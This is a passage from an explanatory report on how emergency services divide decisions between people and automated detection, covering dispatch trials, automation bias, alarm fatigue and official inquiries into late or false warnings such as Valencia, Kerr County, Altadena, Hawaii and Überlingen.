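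Programmes that have days to act could allow more human intervention, and some do. Red Cross plans for early action can include a stop mechanism, which halts spending if the forecast improves after the trigger. There is apparently no public tally of its use comparable to JMA's list of warnings. A catastrophe bond allows no intervention. An official who had seen the damage in St Elizabeth after Beryl could not have released any of the money, and investors would have charged far more for a bond that gave officials that power.

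## Experiments on people working with automated detection

Randomised trials can show what people would have done without detection software, because chance decides who gets its help. Operating records rarely show this. Researchers have run such trials with ambulance dispatchers, who handle enough emergencies in a year to fill both the group with the software and the group without it.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

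When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher who takes the call has to recognise the arrest and coach the caller in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). This is difficult by telephone. In *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a review of 62 studies, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) report that many patients go on gasping for a while, which callers and dispatchers often mistake for normal breathing.

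*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested a model on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognized 84.1% of the arrests in a median of 44 seconds, while the dispatchers had recognized 72.5% in a median of 54 seconds. But only 21% of the model's alarms were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

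*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same group's later trial of the model on live calls, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The model analyzed each call and updated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator determined whether a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen or the computer only logged it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once.

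Most of the 5,242 calls that entered the trial turned out not to involve a cardiac arrest. The researchers also excluded some real arrests, such as those in which a bystander had started CPR before calling. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
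| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

The result is weaker evidence against the alert than it looks, because dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognized 90.5% of those without the alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests in the period. Following every alert would have added 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point gain the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect. The observed gain of 2.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 6.8, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

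Blomberg and colleagues think that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They say that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training, and they want a model with fewer false alarms. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without one, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

About 82% of the alerts shown were false, but in nearly two-thirds of all false alerts, shown or hidden, the dispatcher had sent a full cardiac-arrest response anyway. An alert mattered only when the dispatcher disagreed with it. Across both groups, there were 1,519 false alerts for which dispatchers had sent a lesser response, and 54 real arrests that they had failed to recognise. If those 54 patients also got a lesser response, an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was correct about 3% of the time. A dispatcher who ignored every such alert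 would then have almost always been right, and might never have learned of the cases where the alert was correct.

Whether dispatchers *should* ignore such alerts depends on whether recognising more arrests justifies the extra emergency responses. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7% more emergency dispatches overall. That could be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, unless the extra trips leave another patient waiting. An ambulance service is better placed to decide this in advance than a dispatcher is during a call. It could, for instance, let the alert send the ambulance while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller.

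### Choosing between patients in Sweden

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed research published since 2021 and found 18 studies, only two of them randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial. The other, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result.

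The experiment took place at two Swedish dispatch centres and covered cases when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In one group, the screen then marked the patient the model rated at highest risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In the other group, the computer hid the result. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient was the sickest according to a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature.

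Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model's advice and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. However, the result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could make it insignificant. They also stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

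Dispatchers in the trial followed the model's advice in 81% of cases. Had they always followed it, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time, which is 3.9 percentage points more than they achieved. That difference comes entirely from the 19% of cases in which they chose a different patient, where the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. Some overrides may still have been sensible. A nurse who has spoken to a patient may know of a need that vital signs don't capture, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not match the need for an ambulance perfectly.

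The colours made almost no difference to the dispatchers, who followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Its choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. The researchers calculated that letting the model decide the high-confidence cases and leaving dispatchers authority over the rest, roughly half of the total, would have given 71.8% correct decisions, almost as many as always following the model.

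The contrast with Copenhagen may be partly due to how dispatchers received the advice. The Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose somebody, and it couldn't cause an ambulance to be sent to a healthy caller who would otherwise have got none. Some apparently wanted it enough to repeat a comparison when the computer hid the answer. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation and was usually wrong.

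### Giving the machine authority to act

In *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (2000), Moray, Inagaki and Itoh let the software act by itself in a simulated industrial process, which neither trial did. They varied how reliably the automation diagnosed faults and whether people managed the faults manually or shared the job with it. The operators could prevent unnecessary shutdowns, but they had difficulty controlling the process while dealing with a fault. The researchers concluded that automation must have final authority when time is critical, which fits Inagaki's mathematical model of the rejected take-off.

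That conclusion applies best to emergencies with a safe state to fall back on, such as a shut-down factory or a stopped train, and less well to evacuations, which can themselves cause serious harm.

Taking authority away from people also affects their trust in the machine. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could act without permission. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when people disagreed with a correct action. When people could not intervene, they continued to trust automation that was completely reliable, but trust tended to fall if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. No flood or fire detector is perfect, so an agency that lets one act alone can expect some loss of trust. Showing staff afterwards why a disputed action was right might limit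 that loss.

Control can also be shared by degrees. At a testbed run by the US weather agency NOAA, forecasters have tried a system that provides continuously updated probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging winds instead of on-or-off warnings. Karstens and colleagues describe its development in *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (2018). Software identified storms and proposed initial probabilities, and forecasters chose among four levels of automation. They issued forecasts on time while concentrating on communication and on how confident they were, both of which emergency managers wanted.

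Over four years, forecasters used the first guesses more as developers improved the software. The researchers concluded that forecasters would need better guidance and displays before they trusted the first guesses enough to use them further. The software in this development project differed each year, so the results are better evidence about when forecasters accept automation than about whether their edits made warnings more accurate.

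Research on hail forecasting offers limited evidence about accuracy. In a student research paper, McCloskey cites a finding that a machine-learning model's next-day probabilities of severe hail are at least as good as those of human forecasters at the national Storm Prediction Center. McCloskey also concludes that forecasters add value by analysing other variables, including non-meteorological ones.

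### When a reviewer makes a good model worse

The Swedish result, in which people with the model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone, is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

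Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer spots and corrects half of its 10 mistakes, but also overturns a tenth of its 90 correct answers. She gains 5 and loses 9, which leaves 86. If the model's accuracy is *a*, her overrides help only if

chance of overriding a wrong answer / chance of overriding a right one > *a* / (1 − *a*).

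When a person can override a model that is right 90% of the time, her overrides improve accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

If conditions change and the model gets only 50 of 100 cases right, the same reviewer, overriding at the same rates, corrects 25 errors and introduces 5, which raises the score to 70. Her review lowered the score in familiar conditions but raises it by 20 in unfamiliar ones. This assumes that she can still spot half of the mistakes, which is optimistic if the conditions are new to her as well. Still, an agency can't judge the value of human review in an unprecedented flood from how reviewers perform in ordinary ones.

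### When the automation fails

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on what happens as machines take over more of a task. Routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

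The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In a flood service, for example, software that maps the likely water level analyses information, while software that recommends which streets to evacuate selects actions. If the software then fails, an officer who has had to plan the evacuation from the map will understand the situation better than one who has been following recommendations.

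Whether the routine gains justify the risk depends on how often failures occur. If heavier automation improves the outcome by 1 unit in every routine case and worsens it by 40 units in every failure, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than one case in 41 is a failure. The failure rate could be well below that threshold in ordinary years but exceed it during the kind of storm the agency bought the system to handle.

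#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, either by following its wrong advice or by missing events it fails to report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both forms in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

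Time pressure makes the bias worse. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with wrong AI advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI is less confident, and found that this reduced the bias further when combined with explanations. When an emergency service can't offer more time, it can still avoid treating a 10-second approval as a serious check.

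The Swedish dispatchers' indifference to the model's confidence looks similar but did little harm, because they and the model performed about equally well when its confidence was low. Deference becomes dangerous when the machine is wrong and the person has better evidence.

#### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one or stop responding. In driving experiments, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*).

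According to a common rule of thumb, an aid that is less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes this rule to Wickens and Dixon. The rule is hard to apply to rare events. The Copenhagen model classified about 97% of all calls correctly, well above that threshold, but only 18% of its alerts were right. Dispatchers notice the alerts, but not the thousands of calls for which the model correctly raised no alert.

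Dispatchers might ignore alerts because they distrusted them from the first day, so evidence of fatigue would be a decline in compliance over time. The Swedish researchers found no significant trend over nearly four years, but their best estimate was that the odds of following the advice fell by about 2% a month. If that decline is real, compliance would have dropped from roughly 87% to 73% over the trial. The data are compatible with both no decline and a substantial one.

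#### Loss of skill

Operators may perform poorly after a failure because they do not notice it, notice it but do not know what state the system is in, or have forgotten how to do the job. Most laboratory experiments last hours or days, so they reveal the first two problems much better than a gradual loss of skill.

Medicine provides some longer-term evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

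Practice also seems to matter in dispatch. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report studies in which dispatchers who had handled more cardiac arrests recognised them better. An evacuation officer may face one major flood in a career, so may never develop much skill to lose or to rely on. Inagaki suggests that occasionally changing the level of automation may help keep operators involved. A flood service could do this by having staff forecast some minor floods before seeing the model's output.

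### A test of "structured" AI decisions

Some researchers argue that AI systems should make disaster decisions themselves if designers give the process enough structure. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) divided the work into five steps. At each step, a classifier assessed a tweet with a photograph, a satellite image or a drone image. A second program then used the classifier's confidence scores to pick a label, such as "informative" or "severe damage", or to request more data. The system was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.3% for 61 people with disaster experience.

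The people worked through the same five steps as the system but didn't see the classifier's scores, so the comparison doesn't test the value of structure. Dcruz and colleagues also tested a simple program that always chose the label with the highest score, which was right 82% of the time. About three-quarters of the system's lead over people therefore came from the classifier, and the remaining 6 percentage points came from the system's own decision-making program. For a fair test of human judgement, people would also need to see the scores.

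It is also unclear whether the task required emergency expertise. Only 12 participants worked in disaster relief, and they did no better than people who had been disaster victims. Participants did not have to decide which street a rescue team should go to first. The researchers attribute lower accuracy among the people who completed the most scenarios to fatigue, but the volunteer who completed the most was slightly more accurate than volunteers as a group.

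The reported scores are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the system earned the maximum of 5 points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would make its average at least 4.6 on the paper's scale, but it gives the average as 1.4. The study is reasonable evidence that a classifier can label disaster tweets and images more accurately than people with some experience of disasters, but it gives little reason to let a classifier direct a response.

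Most research on AI in dispatch stops even earlier. Lee and colleagues found 11 studies that developed a model and tested it on past data. None tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its probabilities were calibrated. The Copenhagen model shows why testing on past data isn't enough. It performed about as well on live calls as on recordings, but it changed little about what dispatchers did.

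### From the laboratory to a crisis

Students may be a fair substitute for professionals in experiments on automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that experienced airline pilots in a simulator made the same kinds of error as students. Findings about trust may apply less well to professionals. Laboratory studies have consistently found that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among railway signallers who used automation at work, understanding how it behaved mattered more.

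Experiments also make failures unrealistically common. A researcher who has a volunteer for an hour has to make the automation fail within that hour. In the cruise-control experiment, the alert failed on the eighth trial. A flood detector may work for ten years before it misses anything important. Its operators will probably be less watchful than volunteers who suspect a trick, so laboratory results may understate the problem.

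The dispatch trials avoid these weaknesses because they involved real staff and patients, but they covered familiar emergencies. The Swedish trial included only low-priority patients, for safety. Disasters are also too rare for such trials. Reliably detecting an improvement in recognition from 80% to 90% takes about 200 emergencies in each group, so a trial on major floods would need about 400 of them, more than any county has.

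Realistic drills could fill part of the gap. An agency could replay the data from a past flood to its duty officers, switch off the detector's alarm for some of them without warning, and measure how long each group takes to order an evacuation. The officers would know that nobody could drown, so they might act more boldly than in a real flood. But the agency would learn whether they notice when the alarm fails silently, and it could repeat the drill with a flood larger than any on record.

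## Official inquiries into late, missing and false warnings

Official inquiries can use phone records, radio logs and testimony to reconstruct how people behaved in a real disaster, often minute by minute. Six well-documented cases include warnings that came late, warnings of dangers that did not exist, and an automatic instruction that contradicted a human one.

| Case | Interval that mattered | Length | Who could act |
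|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia floods, October 2024 | From drafting a phone alert to sending it | 94 minutes | Regional government |
| Central Texas floods, July 2025 | From the first phone warning to the start of evacuation at Camp Mystic | About 1¾ hours | County officials and the camp's directors |
| West Altadena, January 2025 | From a radio report of fire moving west to the evacuation order | 67 minutes | Fire commanders |
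| Hawaii missile alert, January 2018 | From the false alert to the correction on phones | 38 minutes | State emergency agency |
| Los Angeles County alert, January 2025 | From the mistaken alert to the correction | About 20 minutes | County emergency office |
| Überlingen collision, July 2002 | From the automatic instruction to the collision | 36 seconds | The two crews |

None of the official accounts reports that AI was involved in these events. The people involved used conventional sensors, weather and fire models, message-sending software and, at Überlingen, a collision-avoidance system whose rules engineers had written by hand. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how accurate an AI detector would have been.

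### Valencia: an alert that waited

On 29 October 2024, floods around the Spanish city of Valencia killed about 230 people. Managing such a disaster is mainly a regional responsibility in Spain, as AFP's *Spanish judge moves to try ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026) explains. The regional government therefore had the authority to send an ES-Alert, a message that sounds on phones throughout a chosen area. It sent one at 8:11 p.m. The mayor of Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, later testified to her disbelief when it arrived in the middle of rescues, according to Marco (2026), in *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*. ("Dana" is the Spanish name for this kind of storm.)

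The national weather agency had issued its highest level of warning that morning. Particle News, summarising court files, reports that regional officials had a draft phone alert at 6:37 p.m., 94 minutes before the alert went out. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, could not reach the region's president, Carlos Mazón, between 6:30 and 7:43 p.m., according to her call log, which Ara's *The DANA judge* describes. The log doesn't prove that she was waiting for his permission, but officials were discussing the alert during that time.

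Pradas's defence is that the region lacked the information to warn anyone. Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reports that the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejected this argument. The river authority's messages partly support the defence. They put the flow in the Poyo ravine, where most of the victims died, at 264 cubic metres a second around midday and only 29 soon after 4 p.m. The next message about the ravine, at 6:43 p.m., gave 1,686. Officials therefore went two and a half hours without an update on the ravine, but that doesn't explain the 88 minutes between the 6:43 message and the public alert.

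A trigger linked to the gauge would have closed both gaps. Set at 150 cubic metres a second, it would have sent an alert around midday, apparently too early, and another before the 6:43 message. But it would have sent a prewritten text. The officials who drafted the actual alert were worried mainly about the Forata dam, and their message told people across the province to avoid travel. *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that the judge considers staying indoors the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages. An earlier alert with the same advice might have kept some of them in places that were about to flood.

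The criminal case was still open in November 2026. In March, a higher court had refused to put Mazón on trial, finding no evidence of a legal violation (AFP, *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods*, 2026). In October, the judge in the case wrote that there were clear signs that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in one district (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). She declined to open speculative investigations of local mayors because they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency (Marco, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, 2026).

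### Central Texas: a warning without a plan

At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued the first public warning, a flash flood warning sent to phones in part of Kerr County, Texas, including the community of Hunt. The Guadalupe River reached flood stage at Hunt at about 3 a.m. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives the lead time there as 106 minutes, well above the service's goal of 65. The river crested at Hunt at 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., and the floods killed at least 135 people across the region.

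Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26 minutes of warning, although forecasters had expected a flood there. At 3:33 a.m. they issued a river flood warning for the town, but the service does not send warnings of that type to phones, broadcasters or its own weather radio. The phone alert for Kerrville came with a separate flash flood warning at 5:34 a.m. An automatic link between the two systems could have given people there two more hours of warning without taking authority away from any official.

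Lead times of 106 and 26 minutes average 66 minutes, which meets the goal. The Weather Service objected that the goal applies to the average of all flash flood warnings, not to each event. The inspector general replied that averaging hides differences between communities, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026). The inspector general is right, because someone asleep in Kerrville depends on the warning for Kerrville and gets no extra time from a better average.

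Texas law leaves evacuation orders to local officials. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that the county judge, who heads the county government, was away and unaware of the flood, and that the emergency coordinator was sick and asleep, with nobody standing in. From about 3:38 a.m., forecasters phoned the coordinator and the sheriff's office to learn what was happening upstream of Hunt, where the river's South Fork has no gauges. They did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the coordinator until 6:19. The rule of asking a person but acting if no reply comes worked here, because the forecasters upgraded the warning to a flash flood emergency at 4:03, using only radar and rain gauges.

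Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls upstream of Hunt, lost 28 people. Under its written flood plan, campers were to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions. Around 2:30 a.m., counsellors from two cabins ran to the office to report water coming in, and the camp's directors sent them back. The evacuation began only after a guard radioed shortly before 3 a.m. that his gatehouse was flooding. The committees concluded that until then everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground.

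Sending the public alert more automatically would have made little difference at the camp, because the 1:14 a.m. warning needed no approval from the county and the camp did not allow phones in its cabins. Linking the warning to the camp's loudspeakers could have woken the girls, but they also needed to know that it meant "walk uphill". A rule to walk uphill at every flash flood warning would have caused little disruption, since the Weather Service issued only two for the camp during its summer season between October 2007 and 1 July 2025. From 2002 to 2007, when the service still warned whole counties at a time, there were 34, on 21 different days. More precise warnings make an automatic response more practical because they trigger it less often.

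Better forecasts the day before might have helped. The state's chief emergency meteorologist told the Kerr County Lead, a local news site, that computer models did poorly at predicting where the heaviest rain would fall. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, by June 2026, legislators said new laws had dealt with all but one of the failings the investigators identified. They left the remaining problem, that counsellors could not contact the camp's owners, for the session that begins in January 2027. Civil lawsuits were still pending.

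### West Altadena: information that did not reach the commanders

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, in Los Angeles County. High winds grounded all aircraft half an hour later. The county began ordering people east of Lake Avenue to leave at 7:26 p.m., but did not order anyone west of it to leave until 3:25 the next morning. Eighteen people died in west Altadena, according to *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), a news story from the fire research institute FSRI.

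During the Eaton fire, no single person could both decide on an evacuation alert and send it. Fire commanders chose the zones and told a representative of the county's emergency office, who relayed them to colleagues at an operations centre. According to Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), written by the consulting firm Citygate, commanders heard a radio report at 2:18 a.m. that fire was moving west. The operations centre received the list of zones at about 3:00 and sent the order at 3:25. Software could probably have saved most of those last 25 minutes.

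Citygate found that commanders had not failed by ordering the evacuation when they did, because they did not know earlier that the fire was heading west. It also noted that the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m. But the front's position is the wrong measure of the danger to residents, because flying embers can ignite houses ahead of it. Extracts from an earlier review, which Los Angeles County published, put the first confirmed building fire west of the avenue at 12:55 a.m. Dispatchers received at least 14 reports of fire in west Altadena before the evacuation order, according to a story on the syndication site ArcaMax. The county therefore had much of the information, but it had not reached the people with authority to order the evacuation.

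Software that counted emergency calls by evacuation zone could have shown commanders the pattern, but they would still have needed to check it. People had reported fire west of Lake Avenue as early as 10:50 p.m., but none of the addresses they gave appears in the state's later list of damaged buildings.

Computer forecasts of the fire's spread would have helped less. Citygate explains that the available models work for vegetation but not for streets of houses, and that analysts have to correct them with fresh observations, which nobody could collect without aircraft. Satellites were producing heat maps of the fire every 15 to 45 minutes, but commanders could not access them that night. *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) says the department has since adopted those maps and is testing another satellite service.

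The simplest automatic rule, which needs no sensors, would be to send a warning to every zone next to one under an evacuation order. Commanders sometimes sent such warnings, which do not oblige anyone to leave, but this was not county policy. If it had been, west Altadena would have received a warning by 9 p.m., when zones just east of Lake Avenue were ordered to evacuate. Its first alert came more than six hours later. However, an earlier warning might have added traffic that slowed people fleeing the eastern neighbourhoods, where houses were already burning. Some people also might not have received it. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reports that power cuts had shut down mobile phone towers.

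McChrystal Group's presentation of that earlier review, *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review*, identifies gaps in decision authority as one of the main causes of the evacuation problems. A California state audit published on 1 December 2026 also cited delayed evacuation alerts, communication failures and planning gaps (MyNewsLA, *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires*, 2026). The state's attorney general has opened a separate investigation into the county's response (Los Angeles County, *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*).

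### False alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected a missile. In its final report that April, the US Federal Communications Commission traced the alert to an unannounced drill during a shift change at the state's emergency agency. A supervisor played staff a recorded message that contained the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, the phrase "this is not a drill". The software did not require a second person's approval, so one officer, who said he believed the attack was real, was able to send the live alert by selecting it and clicking "yes" at a confirmation prompt.

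The agency's managers knew within minutes that the alert was false. At 8:12 they cancelled it, but this only stopped the system from sending it to more phones. They had no prepared text for a correction, and they consulted federal officials before sending one at 8:45. The governor knew by 8:09 and wanted to tell the public on Twitter, but he later admitted that he hadn't known his login details. State officials had told residents to expect roughly 12 to 15 minutes' warning of a real missile, less than half the time the correction took.

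After the false alarm, the agency prepared a correction message for future use, which took almost no effort. It also began to require two people to send an alert. This takes longer in a real attack, and two officers who had heard the same confusing recording might both have clicked "yes". A direct link from military sensors to phones would have prevented this false alarm, since an office drill could not have triggered an alert, but it would also have sent any false sensor reading straight to the public.

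The mistaken alert in Los Angeles County came on 9 January 2025, the day after the late order in west Altadena. It was an evacuation warning meant for people near the new Kenneth Fire, but it went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. Representative Robert Garcia's office investigated for Congress and published its findings that May. County staff had selected the correct area. Software from Genasys apparently failed to send that area to the national alert network, possibly because of a network fault, and the alert went to the entire county by default. The text referred only to "your area", so recipients could not tell that it wasn't meant for them. A correction followed about 20 minutes later.

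In this case, the equipment changed a correct human decision. A safer program would block any alert without a defined area and notify the operator immediately and conspicuously. If the alert had silently failed to go out, people near the Kenneth Fire would have had no warning.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

The mid-air collision that Inagaki used to illustrate crews' freedom to reject automatic advice happened over the German town of Überlingen in July 2002. It killed all 71 people on a Russian airliner and a cargo jet. In a 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigators found several failures at the Swiss control centre responsible for that airspace. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual part of his conflict alarm. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw their own alarm about two minutes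 before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

The Swiss controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received an instruction to climb from the automatic collision-avoidance system, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The controller could not see these instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the first automatic instructions.

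The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed the automatic system. The two aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet and collided at about 34,900, so the Russian aircraft's descent alone would have taken it safely below the other. The investigators concluded that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual gave the controller's instructions priority over the automatic system, while the cargo crew followed the automatic system.

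In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of an air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, had made clear in 2003 that pilots must follow the automatic collision-avoidance system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it. Airbus later developed an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre automatically. Flood warnings need a similar rule about precedence. Residents of a town with an automatic siren should know in advance whether to obey it when a police officer tells them to stay.

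### Acting when nobody answers

Some of these delays happened because people had authority and did not use it. A system that acts unless somebody objects within a set time could shorten such delays and still leave people in charge. In Valencia, with a 15-minute limit on objections, the draft alert would have gone out at 6:52 p.m., 79 minutes earlier than it did, unless the officials in the room had blocked it. In Kerr County, the telephone system could have redirected the forecasters' unanswered calls to the fire marshal, whom the county's emergency plan already named as the coordinator's replacement.

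The same rule would not have helped in west Altadena, because no alert was waiting for approval before 2:18 a.m. In Hawaii it could have been harmful, because a drill message that staff left pending during the shift change would have gone out automatically.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know how events turned out, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski measured this effect in a 1995 experiment about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who judged the question before any flood, 24% said the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had then happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

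Memories also change. In the first review of the Eaton Fire, field staff recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that the evacuation should extend far west across the Altadena foothills. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to that review, reports that text messages sent at the time named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, to the east. Someone could still have mentioned Altadena by phone, but without the messages an uncertain memory might have become the accepted account.

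Citygate tried to avoid hindsight by judging commanders only on what they could have known at the time. This is the right standard, but it can excuse an organisation that gave its commanders no way to find out more. Citygate was also working for the county, whose fire department had asked for the investigation. Even independent findings can be interpreted differently, as two news outlets' summaries of an October 2026 review for California's governor show. Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, emphasised a system not designed for such a fire. MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026) emphasised failures by city and county agencies.

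Establishing what an earlier warning would have achieved is even harder. The judge in Valencia believes that it could have prevented many of the deaths. Ara's *Carlos Mazón's role on 29-O* (2026) reports that Mazón's lawyers deny any causal link between officials' decisions and the deaths. To settle this, a court would need to know where each victim was at a given time and what they would have done if they had received the warning.

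Inquiries also have a selection problem, because they examine only the nights that end in disaster. Suppose officials wait for confirmation on 100 stormy nights, and a deadly flood follows on three of them. Inquiries into those three floods will all find that officials waited. Nobody will study the other 97 nights, when waiting spared people a needless evacuation. An automatic rule would have moved people on all 100 nights, which is worthwhile only if the losses it prevents in each flood outweigh the harm and disruption of about 33 evacuations. By this test, the criticism still holds for Camp Mystic, where acting meant a short walk uphill twice in 17 years, but it might not hold for a whole city.

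Inquiries into false alerts have the opposite bias, because they examine an alarm that should not have sounded and leave out the alerts that the same system sent correctly. A reader would want more human checks after studying only Hawaii, but fewer after studying only Valencia.

Successful warnings also receive less scrutiny. When another severe storm reached the Valencia region in October 2026, the regional government sent six phone alerts and held four coordination meetings, starting two days before the floods, according to El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026). These counts don't show whether all six alerts were necessary or whether residents will still pay attention to the next six, though they look like a great improvement.

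Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence if somebody acts on them in time. In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japanese airliners almost collided because one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from the plane's collision avoidance system. Everyone survived, but the international rules on which instruction to follow stayed unclear until after Überlingen. The US National Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year. Reviewing a random sample of them, including those that no flood followed, would show how often officials waited or acted, and what losses each choice caused.

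## Surveys and expert reviews: which decisions people should keep

Emergency managers and science academies have recently set out how they want to divide work between software and people. They broadly agree that software should advise and people should decide. Most of this is opinion rather than a measurement of who decides better.

### What emergency managers would hand over

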